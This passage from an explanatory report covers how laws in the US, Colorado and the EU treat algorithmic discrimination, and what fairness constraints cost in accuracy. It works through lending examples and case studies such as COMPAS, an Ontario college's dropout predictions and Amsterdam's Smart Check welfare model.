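Courts have the final say on what the credit act means. The bureau acknowledges that two federal appeals courts have read the act to allow disparate-impact claims, although a higher court later set aside one of those decisions. A former CFPB official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* thinks judges may reject the new rule. A national lender that stopped measuring gaps between groups would therefore take a considerable risk.

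### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, removes that duty and applies from 1 January 2027.

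Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* describes the new law as focused on notice, disclosure, record-keeping and human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says companies can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims.

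The state has moved away from a rule that would have required companies to look for gaps between groups, and toward rights for individual applicants. Human review may reverse a wrong refusal, but it doesn't replace a search for those gaps.

### Group adjustments and sensitive data in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, which a firm can justify if its rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. It also allows some positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let a man's individual circumstances outweigh the preference. An automatic group threshold looks more like the *Kalanke* rule. Unlike either rule, it can also favour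 someone with a lower score.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits the grounds on which firms may process special categories of data, which include race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't among them, so checking for a gender gap is legally easier than checking for a racial one.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates an exception for correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or have them developed. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extended it to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. The new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets six conditions:

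- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- The firm limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- The firm controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The firm records why it needed the data.

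These conditions suit a constraint applied in training, because the developer can use the data and then delete it. They are harder to meet with group thresholds, because the lender must know every new applicant's group for as long as it uses the thresholds. A fairness monitor also needs group data continuously. A lender could argue that detecting bias is a continuing task, but it would have to show that the processing was strictly necessary throughout. For companies that use high-risk systems, and for all other AI, the article permits the processing but does not require them to look for bias.

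The exception has been in force since 27 July 2026, but the main duties for high-risk systems start later. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit assessment. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years by making no significant changes to its design.

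### Human oversight and automated decisions

One of those duties is human oversight, in Article 14 of the AI Act, which the amendment left unchanged. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on its output, override its decisions and stop it. Companies that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article sets no standard for how often overseers must catch errors, so a company could meet these requirements even if its reviewers fail to correct a model's bias, as many reviewers in experiments do.

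Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a separate right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The article also restricts automated decisions based on special categories of data, which is a further obstacle to thresholds that depend on race.

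A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a person has the final say. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant credit. Article 22 would therefore still apply if a loan officer approved or refused almost everyone according to the score.

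Referring doubtful cases to a person only partly avoids the problem. If the lender refers 15% of its applicants, the model still decides the other 85% alone. The lender would need one of the exceptions for those decisions, and staff to reconsider any that applicants contest.

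## How much accuracy is lost

A model with useful scores usually loses accuracy when it has to meet a fairness constraint, because the operator must make some decisions that the scores alone would not justify. The loss depends on how many decisions change and how close the affected people's scores are to the threshold.

### The cost of one reversed decision

If an applicant has a calibrated score of $p$, approving them is right with probability $p$ and refusing them is right with probability $1-p$. Replacing the better decision with the worse one therefore lowers the expected number of correct decisions by $|2p-1|$. If $R$ is the set of reversed decisions among $N$ people, the expected loss of accuracy is

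$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in R} |2p_i - 1|$$

For the lender with 200 applicants, each decision reversed at a score of 0.4 or 0.6 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, and each one reversed at 0.2 or 0.8 lowers it by 0.6.

| Change to the lender's decisions | Ratio of approval rates | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 16 more people in B who score 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.6 points |
| Refuse 20 people in A who score 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.0 points |
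| Approve 16 more people in B who score 0.2 | 0.80 | 4.8 points |
| Give each group 55 loans | 1.00 | 3.0 points |

The third row shows how much a badly chosen method can add to the cost of the same constraint.

If scores are spread smoothly, the first decisions to change are close to coin tosses and cost almost nothing. Let $f$ be the density of a group's scores near 0.5. Moving that group's threshold by $\delta$ changes its approval rate by $r = f\delta$ and lowers its accuracy by

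$$\int_0^{\delta} 2x f\,dx = f\delta^2 = \frac{r^2}{f}$$

If the density of scores near the threshold is 1, closing a 30-point gap by moving each group's rate 15 points lowers accuracy by 2.25 points. Closing half the gap lowers it by only 0.56 points, so allowing even a modest gap to remain avoids much of the loss. Doubling the density halves both losses.

A more accurate model can lose more accuracy under the same constraint. If the lender's middle bands scored 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the model would start at 75% accuracy, and giving each group 55 loans would lower accuracy by 6 points instead of 3, to 69%. That is still higher than the 67% it gets with the original scores.

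### When the records are wrong

Accuracy here is measured against recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose clerks wrongly marked many people in B as defaulters, and those who score 0.4 actually repay 55% of the time. Approving 16 more of them to meet the constraint would raise true accuracy by 0.8 points, although accuracy measured on the lender's data would fall by 1.6 points.

Testing on biased data can also hide a constraint's failure. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) add known biases to artificial training data, then compare a model's predictions with the original, unbiased labels. In one of their examples, a fairness method seemed to improve the model when tested on the biased data, but made little difference when tested on the unbiased labels.

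A theorem by Blum and Stangl states that if a group is under-represented in the training data, an equalized odds constraint can, under certain conditions, recover the most accurate classifier possible. In simulations testing the theorem, this took a lot of data, even for simple regression models. With smaller datasets and mild or moderate under-representation, the constrained model did no better than an unconstrained one.

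With other kinds of bias, such as when base rates differ between groups or one group's labels contain more errors, the most accurate classifier violates equalized odds, so any model that satisfies the constraint is less accurate. An operator who says a constraint won't reduce accuracy because the data are biased therefore needs to know what kind of bias the data have.

### Public safety in Broward County

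Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which makes little sense for detention before trial. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, instead measure the benefit of a detention rule as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d(X)\,(p - c)\big]$$

where $d(X)$ is 1 if the court detains a defendant and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the defendant's risk of committing a violent crime if released, and $c$ is the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining someone is worthwhile when $p$ is above $c$, so without a constraint the best rule is one threshold for everyone. They prove that the best rule under demographic parity, or under equal false positive rates, generally needs a different threshold for each group.

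The cost estimate uses records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from the COMPAS data and a risk model trained for the study without race as an input. Every rule detained 30% of defendants overall. A single risk threshold for everyone detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

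| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These figures are estimates from past records, and no court adopted the rules. "Violent crime" here means an arrest for a violent crime within two years. If police were more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the model would overstate their risk and the table would overstate the harm from the constraints.

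### Small losses in public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found almost no loss of accuracy in four settings where an organisation can help only so many people or inspect only so many buildings.

| Setting | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | Race and ethnicity |
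| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Serious safety violations | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Student support in El Salvador | Dropping out of school | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
| School crowdfunding in the United States | Failure to reach a funding goal | Higher- and lower-poverty schools |

The researchers ranked cases by risk and selected those at the top of the list, which meant 500 people in the Kansas programme. They measured fairness by recall (the true positive rate) and accuracy by precision (the positive predictive value). Before any adjustment, recall was at least 50% higher for one group than for another in the typical model they report, and the disparity reached 250% in El Salvador.

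The researchers set group thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period. Recall became much more equal across groups. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting, and none of these changes was statistically significant. In Kansas, where roughly half of the people on the list would return to jail, a one-point drop in precision means reaching about 245 of them instead of 250.

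### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from the units, because the same result can look large or small depending on which measure a researcher reports. Suppose that under a single threshold in Broward County, 10% of released defendants would commit a violent crime. The court releases 700 of every 1,000 defendants, so 70 would commit one. A 9% increase is about 6 more crimes. Because the number of detainees is fixed, the court also detains about 6 fewer people who would have committed one. Precision among the 300 detainees therefore falls by about 2 percentage points, while overall accuracy falls by 1.3 points.

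The remaining difference depends on who changes places. When the length of the list is fixed,

$$\text{loss of precision} = \text{share of the list replaced} \times \text{average difference in risk}$$

In this example, the court replaces 17% of its detainees, and those it releases are about 12 points more likely to commit a violent crime than those who take their places. A public programme that replaced 17% of its list could keep the loss below one point only if the average difference in risk were below 6 points.

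Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why their losses were small, but they did not test either. First, a short list has a high cutoff, and people just below it are also likely to need help, so small changes in the thresholds can equalise recall. Second, the models may have predicted about equally well for each group. In Kansas, precision was almost unaffected at every list length they tried, which suggests that a short list was not the main reason there.

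*Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) shows that a short list limits how much overall accuracy can fall. El Salvador's list had 10,000 places for about 300,000 students, so even if a constraint replaced every student on it, accuracy could fall by at most 6.7 percentage points. The paper gives a bound half as large, but replacing one student with another can turn two correct decisions into mistakes. In the paper's experiments, the accuracy loss was largest when the number of people selected was close to what an unconstrained model would choose, and smaller when the operator selected far fewer or far more.

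That limit doesn't apply to precision, which sometimes changed sharply when resources were scarce. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove that the loss from requiring equal opportunity has no upper limit when a model has much more information about one group than another.

Suppose a clinic has 20 appointments and two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 sick people in each. The model can identify every sick person in the first group but knows nothing about individuals in the second. Giving all 20 appointments to the first group reaches 20 sick people. Equal opportunity would require about 18 appointments to go to the second group, mostly to healthy people, and the clinic would reach fewer than 4 sick people in total. If each group had 10,000 people and still only 100 sick people, the clinic would typically reach none under equal opportunity.

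Demographic parity would split the appointments equally and reach 11 sick people, more than equal opportunity reaches in this example. Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a weaker version of equal opportunity that counts only the sick people a clinic could reach in a group if it gave that group every appointment. Here, it also leads to an equal split. The losses in the four public programmes are therefore a poor guide for an operator that has much less data on one group.

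### Comparing methods fairly

An operator may also lose accuracy by picking the wrong method. Since 2016, researchers have proposed many alternatives to group thresholds, often reporting better results. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identify two common flaws in these comparisons. The new method may start from a more accurate model, which gives it an advantage unrelated to fairness. Researchers may also let the new method leave a small gap in error rates between groups, while usually requiring group thresholds to remove the gap completely.

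Their remedy for the first flaw is unprocessing. Suppose model A is 80% accurate with an error-rate gap of 0.30, and model B, trained under a constraint, is 78% accurate with a gap of 0.10. Neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing keeps B's scores but sets each group's threshold to maximize overall accuracy, ignoring the gap. If B then reaches only 79%, A probably has the better scores, and adjusting A's thresholds until its gap is also 0.10 should give at least 78% accuracy. For the second flaw, they wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

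The study tested 11,000 models on six datasets, with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records each. Each version of the test involved training 1,000 models, using 50 settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method (including none). One of the fairness methods was the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, and models that used it took about ten times as long to train as ordinary models.

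In every test, the researchers picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its group thresholds. At each level of the error-rate gap, the adjusted model matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. This is strong evidence that a team working with tabular data should build the most accurate model it can and then adjust the thresholds.

On three of the five census tasks, the winning model came from a fairness method. Unprocessing removes the constraint's effect on the thresholds, so that method must have produced better scores. Its extra computing time may be one reason.

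The conclusion covers only error rates and tabular data, and the theory behind it assumes that the scores are close to the best possible predictions. Some operators also cannot use group thresholds. US lenders, for example, cannot set them by race or sex.

### Later tests of group thresholds

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) supports the finding with tests on artificial records that developers generate to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Post-processing gave better trade-offs than changing the data or the training.

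*Reranking individuals* (2024) notes that a group threshold is the best tool only if people within each group are already ranked correctly, because the threshold never changes their order. Suppose an employer's appraisals marked down mothers but not other women. A lower threshold for all women would help many who had faced no bias, while mothers would still rank too low. The employer would have to correct the scores instead.

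When a model can't use group membership at the time of a decision, fairness may have to be built in during training. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, using models that learn from many artificial tables and can then make predictions on a new table without retraining. They added a second component that predicts each person's protected attribute, and trained the main model to make that prediction harder. On 120 census tasks, fairness gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than with the strongest ordinary model of this kind, and accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. The most accurate models in the comparison were also among the least fair.

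### Eight evaluations of one method

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tests whether group thresholds reliably close gaps across different uses. It applies Fairlearn's threshold tool to data on criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, healthcare and education, with up to three models for each. One dataset appears twice, so the eight evaluations draw on seven independent sources. The table shows how the demographic parity difference changed.

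| Gap before the adjustment | Combinations of model and dataset | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.07 to 0.09 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

All five failures in the first row have a technical explanation. Four come from the COMPAS and census data, where tiny groups distorted the gap, as they did in the same paper's monitoring test. For one census model, the gap rose from 0.30 to 0.37 when every group was included, but fell to 0.08 when only groups of at least 30 people were. The other three of these four failures also disappeared with that minimum.

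The fifth involved a random forest that predicted students' results. The tool chose its thresholds on the same records used to train the model. A random forest can almost memorise its training data, so its scores for those students were far more certain than its scores for new ones. The thresholds therefore didn't work for new students, and the gap rose from 0.24 to 0.36. When the study set the thresholds on records the model hadn't seen, the gap fell to 0.01. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes another fairness toolkit, recommends separate validation data for the same reason.

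The three failures in the last row were small. In the largest, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.03, and in another it rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. These failures are a good reason not to adjust a model that already has almost no gap, but they don't show serious harm.

In the consumer loan data, the ratio improved but the outcome got worse. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. The adjustment lowered this ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of all borrowers defaulted.

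### A change of objective

The constraint may not have caused most of that increase. The original models used the usual threshold of 0.5, but the tool chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. With calibrated scores and no fairness constraint, the best threshold for balanced accuracy is the base rate. On the loan data, this means predicting default for anyone whose risk is above 20%, instead of 50%.

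Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers default. A model that predicts no defaults is 80% accurate. A model that flags 400 people and catches 130 of the defaulters is 66% accurate, although its balanced accuracy is higher (66% against 50%). Switching from the first model to the second lowers accuracy by 14 points, even with no fairness constraint.

The paper acknowledges that its accuracy losses partly reflect this change of objective. The study didn't include an unconstrained model with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy, which it needed to separate the two effects, so its figures are unreliable estimates of the accuracy lost to fairness. On the law school data, three models reduced the gap by 96% to 97%, but one lost 1 point of accuracy and the other two lost about 15. The paper treats the 1-point loss as evidence that a large gain in fairness can come with little loss of accuracy, but that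 figure also includes the effect of the changed objective.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how much the choice of accuracy measure can matter, using some of the same census tasks as Cruz and Hardt. Thresholds for equalized odds lowered ordinary accuracy by 13.3 points but balanced accuracy by only 5.7. When the thresholds narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's in only 1.7% of cases.

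These losses do not contradict Cruz and Hardt's recommendation, because group thresholds can be the best available method and still lose a lot of accuracy when the constraint is strict. Tomar's main tests used logistic regression and set thresholds for full equality across many groups. Cruz and Hardt started from the most accurate of many models, compared at most four racial groups and allowed some gap to remain.

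### Image models

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared 12 bias-mitigation methods on seven image datasets, including faces and skin conditions. They first extensively tuned an ordinary model, then looked for methods that narrowed the accuracy gap between groups without making the model less accurate for either group.

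Many fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned ordinary model. The optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model during training) and its learning rate affected both accuracy and fairness, so earlier studies that tuned only their own method may have exaggerated its benefits. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, gave the most dependable improvement and narrowed fairness gaps without lowering accuracy.

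They also tested models that process both images and text, including Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 4 Scout. These were more accurate on average but still had gaps between groups, and larger versions typically brought only small improvements.

Better training can close a gap in accuracy between groups because the model can learn to make fewer errors on the group it had been getting wrong. But it can't close a gap in approval rates caused by different base rates, because even perfect predictions would leave that gap.

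## Who gains, who loses, and what happens after deployment

Rules with the same gap between groups and the same accuracy can benefit different people. The lender with 200 applicants can approve 55 people in each group, 40 in each or 70 in each. All three rules give perfect parity and lower accuracy from 70% to 67%.

| Loans in A and B | Accuracy | Repayers with loans in A | Repayers with loans in B | Loans that default |
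|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 40 (original) | 70% | 50 | 28 | 32 |
| 55 and 55 | 67% | 41 | 34 | 35 |
| 40 and 40 | 67% | 32 | 28 | 20 |
| 70 and 70 | 67% | 50 | 40 | 50 |

If the lender makes 40 loans in each group, it turns down 30 people in A, 18 of whom would repay, and nobody in B gains. This is called leveling down, and Imana and colleagues also saw it with one ad in Meta's system.

The lender may even prefer to level down. Suppose it earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 1.2 on each default. Its original rule earns 39.6 units. Of the three equal rules, making 40 loans in each group earns the most (36 units), followed by 55 (33) and 70 (30). A lender that has to meet parity but is otherwise free to maximise profit would therefore choose the 40-loan rule.

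### Image models that got worse for everyone

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that fairness methods made models less accurate for every group. The models predicted attributes, such as whether someone is wearing glasses, from the celebrity photographs in the CelebA dataset. The researchers compared accuracy for people labelled male with accuracy for everyone else, averaged over 13 attributes. All the existing methods they tested lowered accuracy for the group on which the model was already less accurate.

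The explanation starts with the size of the models. A large neural network can label almost all its training images correctly, so both groups' error rates on those images are close to zero, and a constraint that compares them has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the extra errors a model makes on new images from each group, then

$$\text{gap} \approx |V_A - V_B|$$

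A method that doesn't use held-out images can't identify which group has the larger $V$. It can still shrink the gap by making the model worse, because a model that guesses at random has the same true positive rate in every group. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85% in one group and from 90% to 83% in the other, the gap narrows from 5 points to 2. In a study that reports only the gap and overall accuracy, this will look like an ordinary trade-off.

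Zietlow and colleagues did better by improving the training data. They used held-out images to find the group with the worst accuracy, then created more training examples for that group with an image generator. In a test with four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person had the attribute, accuracy for the worst group rose from 62% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell from 87% to 86%.

With only two groups and a smaller training set, accuracy for the worse-off group rose by a quarter of a point, while the gap in true positive rates widened from 23 points to 25. An auditor who looked only at that gap would have rejected the model, even though it was slightly more accurate for the worse-off group. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its accuracy for the worst group and collecting more data on that group.

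### Gains and losses in tabular data

Models that score people from tables of data, as most lenders' models do, behave differently. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, using five datasets and four kinds of model. Thirty-two of the tasks compared an advantaged group with a disadvantaged one, which gives 256 combinations of method and task. The table shows how often each rate changed by a statistically significant amount.

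| Rate | Advantaged group: rose | Advantaged group: fell | Disadvantaged group: rose | Disadvantaged group: fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive decisions | 7% | 52% | 64% | 3% |
| True positive rate | 7% | 51% | 55% | 4% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 46% | 61% | 3% |

With tabular data, the disadvantaged group usually gained, unlike in the image study. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the tabular models still got an average of 9% of their training cases wrong, so a constraint could move errors from one group to the other.

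They call the pattern zero-sum, which is a little strong, because nothing in these tasks fixed the total number of positive decisions. They also counted each group's changes separately, so the table doesn't show how often a gain and a loss happened together. For positive decisions, it must have been in at least 41 of the 256 combinations. But they found that the more a method narrowed the gap, the more the advantaged group tended to lose and the disadvantaged group to gain.

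The pattern held in the other 12 tasks, which divided people into four groups by two attributes, such as sex and race. The least favoured group received more positive decisions in 57 of 84 combinations, and the most favoured received fewer in 41. Results for the second most favoured group were evenly split.

Chen and colleagues then took MirrorFair, the method they considered the best available, and applied it only to the disadvantaged group. Compared with applying it to both groups, this left the disadvantaged group about equally well off in 31 of 32 tasks and gave the advantaged group more positive decisions in 19. Accuracy was about the same in 28. But the result was less fair by the usual measure, demographic parity difference, which was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one.

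If the lender did something similar, it could keep A's 70 approvals and raise B's to 55. Nobody would lose a loan, accuracy would be 68.5%, and half of the original 30-point gap would remain. But the lender would have to fund 125 loans instead of 110. In the experiments, the restricted method raised the overall rate of positive decisions by 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair. An increase like this matters little when the model predicts reoffending, but it matters more when a fixed budget has to cover every positive decision.

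### Minimum standards instead of equal ones

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers level down because they measure fairness only as a gap between groups. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" because developers treat equality as the only thing that matters without defending that view.

One objection to fairness constraints is that they can harm one group without helping anyone else. If a lender moves 15 loans from group A to group B, people in B gain what people in A lose, so the objection doesn't apply. It does apply if the lender refuses 30 more people in A and makes no new loans. The harm is plainer in medicine. If a cancer test finds 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another, a developer can close the gap by missing more cancers in the first group.

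Mittelstadt and colleagues add that leveling down shows too little concern for the people it harms, can stigmatise groups and weaken solidarity between them, and wastes a chance to reduce real inequality. They also argue that few theories of justice support it. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, so neither group has reason to welcome a loss that helps nobody. Even egalitarians usually value things besides equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that leveling down might sometimes be justified, for example to bring about social change, but find that developers don't collect the evidence needed to justify it.

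Their remedy is a minimum rate for every group in place of an equal one:

$$\text{TPR}_g \ge m \quad \text{for every group } g$$

Suppose the lender sets the minimum $m$ at 0.75. Group A already exceeds it, at 0.83. Group B is at 0.61, so the lender must approve about 16 more people in Group B who score 0.4. Accuracy falls to 68.4%. Group A keeps all its loans, since cutting its approvals would not help meet the minimum.

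If the lender has money for only 110 loans, however, it can't bring both groups to a true positive rate of 0.75. The highest minimum it can guarantee is 0.71, which requires moving about 12 loans from A to B and makes the two groups' rates equal. So although a minimum standard prevents losses that help no one, group A still loses loans when the budget is too small.

Somebody also has to choose the minimum and the rate it applies to. A lender could meet any minimum true positive rate by approving everyone. Zietlow and colleagues point out this weakness in judging models by that rate. The standard therefore also needs a limit on false positives.

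### Students who disappear from a list

Many colleges buy software that predicts which students won't finish their programmes, so that advisors can contact them early. The college usually can't change the model, only what it does with the scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of adjusting such predictions, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They couldn't run the methods on the vendor's model, so they built a similar one and treated it as closed to inspection. They measured the results on 42,138 records they had set aside.

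Here a positive prediction is a prediction that a student will succeed. A false positive is a struggling student whom no advisor contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an advisor's time. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method and attribute | Group | Struggling students missed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification with bias scores, gender | Women | 56% | 84% |
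| | Men | 41% | 73% |
| Reject option, residency | International | 56% | 58% |
| | Domestic | 44% | 38% |
| Bias mitigation, residency | International | 56% | 77% |
| | Domestic | 44% | 44% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction, residency | International | 56% | 9% |
| | Domestic | 44% | 16% |

The first method was meant to give successful men and women the same chance of a correct prediction. It cut the gap from 3.5 points to 0.3, but did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. Based on the published rates, roughly 3,400 of the 4,842 predictions it changed were for struggling students who then dropped off the advisors' lists. McConvey and colleagues call a result like this "fairness theatre" because the measure on the college's dashboard improves while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

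The last method in the table found far more of the struggling students, but only by flagging about half or more of all students. With 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have about 100 to contact in the first weeks of term. The other two methods made little difference. One moved the single threshold slightly, and the other, which fitted a separate model to each group's scores, changed at most 23 predictions.

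The reject option and bias mitigation were both meant to close the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students, but they widened it. The model already predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones, and both methods made further changes in favour of international students. All 706 predictions that bias mitigation changed were for international students. As the researchers had implemented them, both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. This identified the right group for age and gender, where the smallest group also had the lowest predicted success rate, but international students were the smaller group and had the higher rate.

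The researchers then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The reject option narrowed the residency gap from 16 points to 9, but it missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the researchers' version could correct predictions only for a minority group.

Two implementations have this fault, but that is not evidence that the original methods share it. McConvey and colleagues argue that a college that buys a closed system cannot detect such a mistake. That seems too pessimistic, since the college could find this one by comparing predicted success rates before and after the adjustment, using only predictions and group labels.

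A prediction of success also may not benefit the student. A flagged student may feel stigmatised, but a struggling student who isn't flagged gets no offer of help. If the help works, bias mitigation harmed the international students it was supposed to favour. The study can't settle this because its records don't show who received support or whether it helped.

Small groups add another problem, because one person can noticeably change a rate. Only 42 students in the test had a gender other than male or female, or none recorded. The reject option appeared to help them by raising their true positive rate from 67% to 72%, but it correctly identified only one more successful student, 13 instead of 12, and the number of struggling students missed rose from 7 to 10.

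### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A correction that works on past cases can fail on new ones, as happened in Amsterdam. The city built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and documents, and the city ran further analyses for the newsroom.

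The model used 15 features, none of them a protected attribute such as gender or nationality, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements and visit their homes, but a flag didn't mean rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether each flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

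The city measured fairness by the false positive share, which is the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It chose this measure because investigating people without cause harms them, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. The original model's results show that this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
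| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it was harder on Dutch ones. The city's measure also made the bias look smaller than the false positive rate did. The two are related by

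$$\text{false positive share} = \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})$$

The base rate, here the share of applicants who needed investigation, was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. The model was 70% more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong than a Dutch one. Because the base rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants, their false positive share (wrongly flagged applicants as a share of everyone in the group) was only about 30% higher. The base rates depended on caseworkers' judgments, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

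In a test on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Under the existing process, by contrast, caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants, if anything, less often than Dutch ones.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among past applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the opposite for applications that hadn't needed investigation. After retraining, the false positive shares for the two groups were almost equal. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

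The city had corrected only for nationality, and the retrained model was worse for full-time parents. The original model already had a higher false positive rate for them than for other applicants, and retraining increased the difference. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table also widened, as expected from the conflict between criteria when base rates differ.

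In 2023 the city tried the retrained model on all new applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July.) The earlier bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation would be justified was almost the same as under the old process. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

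Part of the failure probably came from setting the threshold too low, at 0.56. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established the cause. The city also couldn't compare the model with the old screening on the same applicants, because the model replaced it completely during the pilot. The women whom the model wrongly flagged might have fared no better under the caseworkers.

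### Loans that lower credit scores

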